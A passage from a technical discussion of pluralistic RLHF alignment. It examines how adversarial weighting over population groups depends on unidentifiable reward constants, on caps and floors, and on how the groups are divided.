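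The mixtures used two to six prompts. Spreading weight over prompts does not imply that the adversary spreads its weight over groups, because a single group may need several prompts to do well on different measures. The losses are also expected values, so if a service draws one prompt at random for each user, a user may still get one that suits them poorly.

### Who decides how much a group counts?

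Chakraborty and colleagues justify leaving the adversary's group weights unconstrained by appealing to the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which, like the difference principle, gives priority to the worst-off. On this view, a cap that limits the weight of a badly served 5% minority to 10% lets the majority outvote it again.

The objection is that the group hardest to please then decides for everyone, and that preference data cannot show which group that is. In the standard model of choice behind RLHF, the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards therefore doesn't change its predicted choices, but it can change which group is worst off. In the chatbot example, $d$ is such a constant. With $\beta=0.5$, raising $d$ from 0 to 0.5 increases the share of long answers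 from half to three quarters, and no number of comparisons could show which value of $d$ is right.

Groups that report their own rewards have an incentive to understate them. A cap on a group's weight limits how much it can gain by doing so, which is a reason to use caps whether or not the majority deserves more influence.

The designer has to set the constants in the rewards before a free adversary can compare the groups. One option is to set every group's reward to zero under the starting model, so that the adversary favors the group that has gained least. The detail group then loses its extra weight, and the chatbot returns to giving each kind of answer half the time. This choice of constants decides the outcome even though the weights are unrestricted. A cap or a floor makes the designer's influence easier to see, because it explicitly limits how much each group can count.

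How the population is divided into groups can also change the weights. Splitting one group into two identical halves has no effect on a free adversary, because the lowest reward stays the same. It also has no effect on caps and floors measured from population shares, because the halves' limits add up to the original limit. Under APPA's softmax, however, each half gets the same exponential term that the whole group had, so their combined weight rises. A designer who uses equal reference weights therefore gives more influence to whichever part of the population the survey happens to divide most finely.
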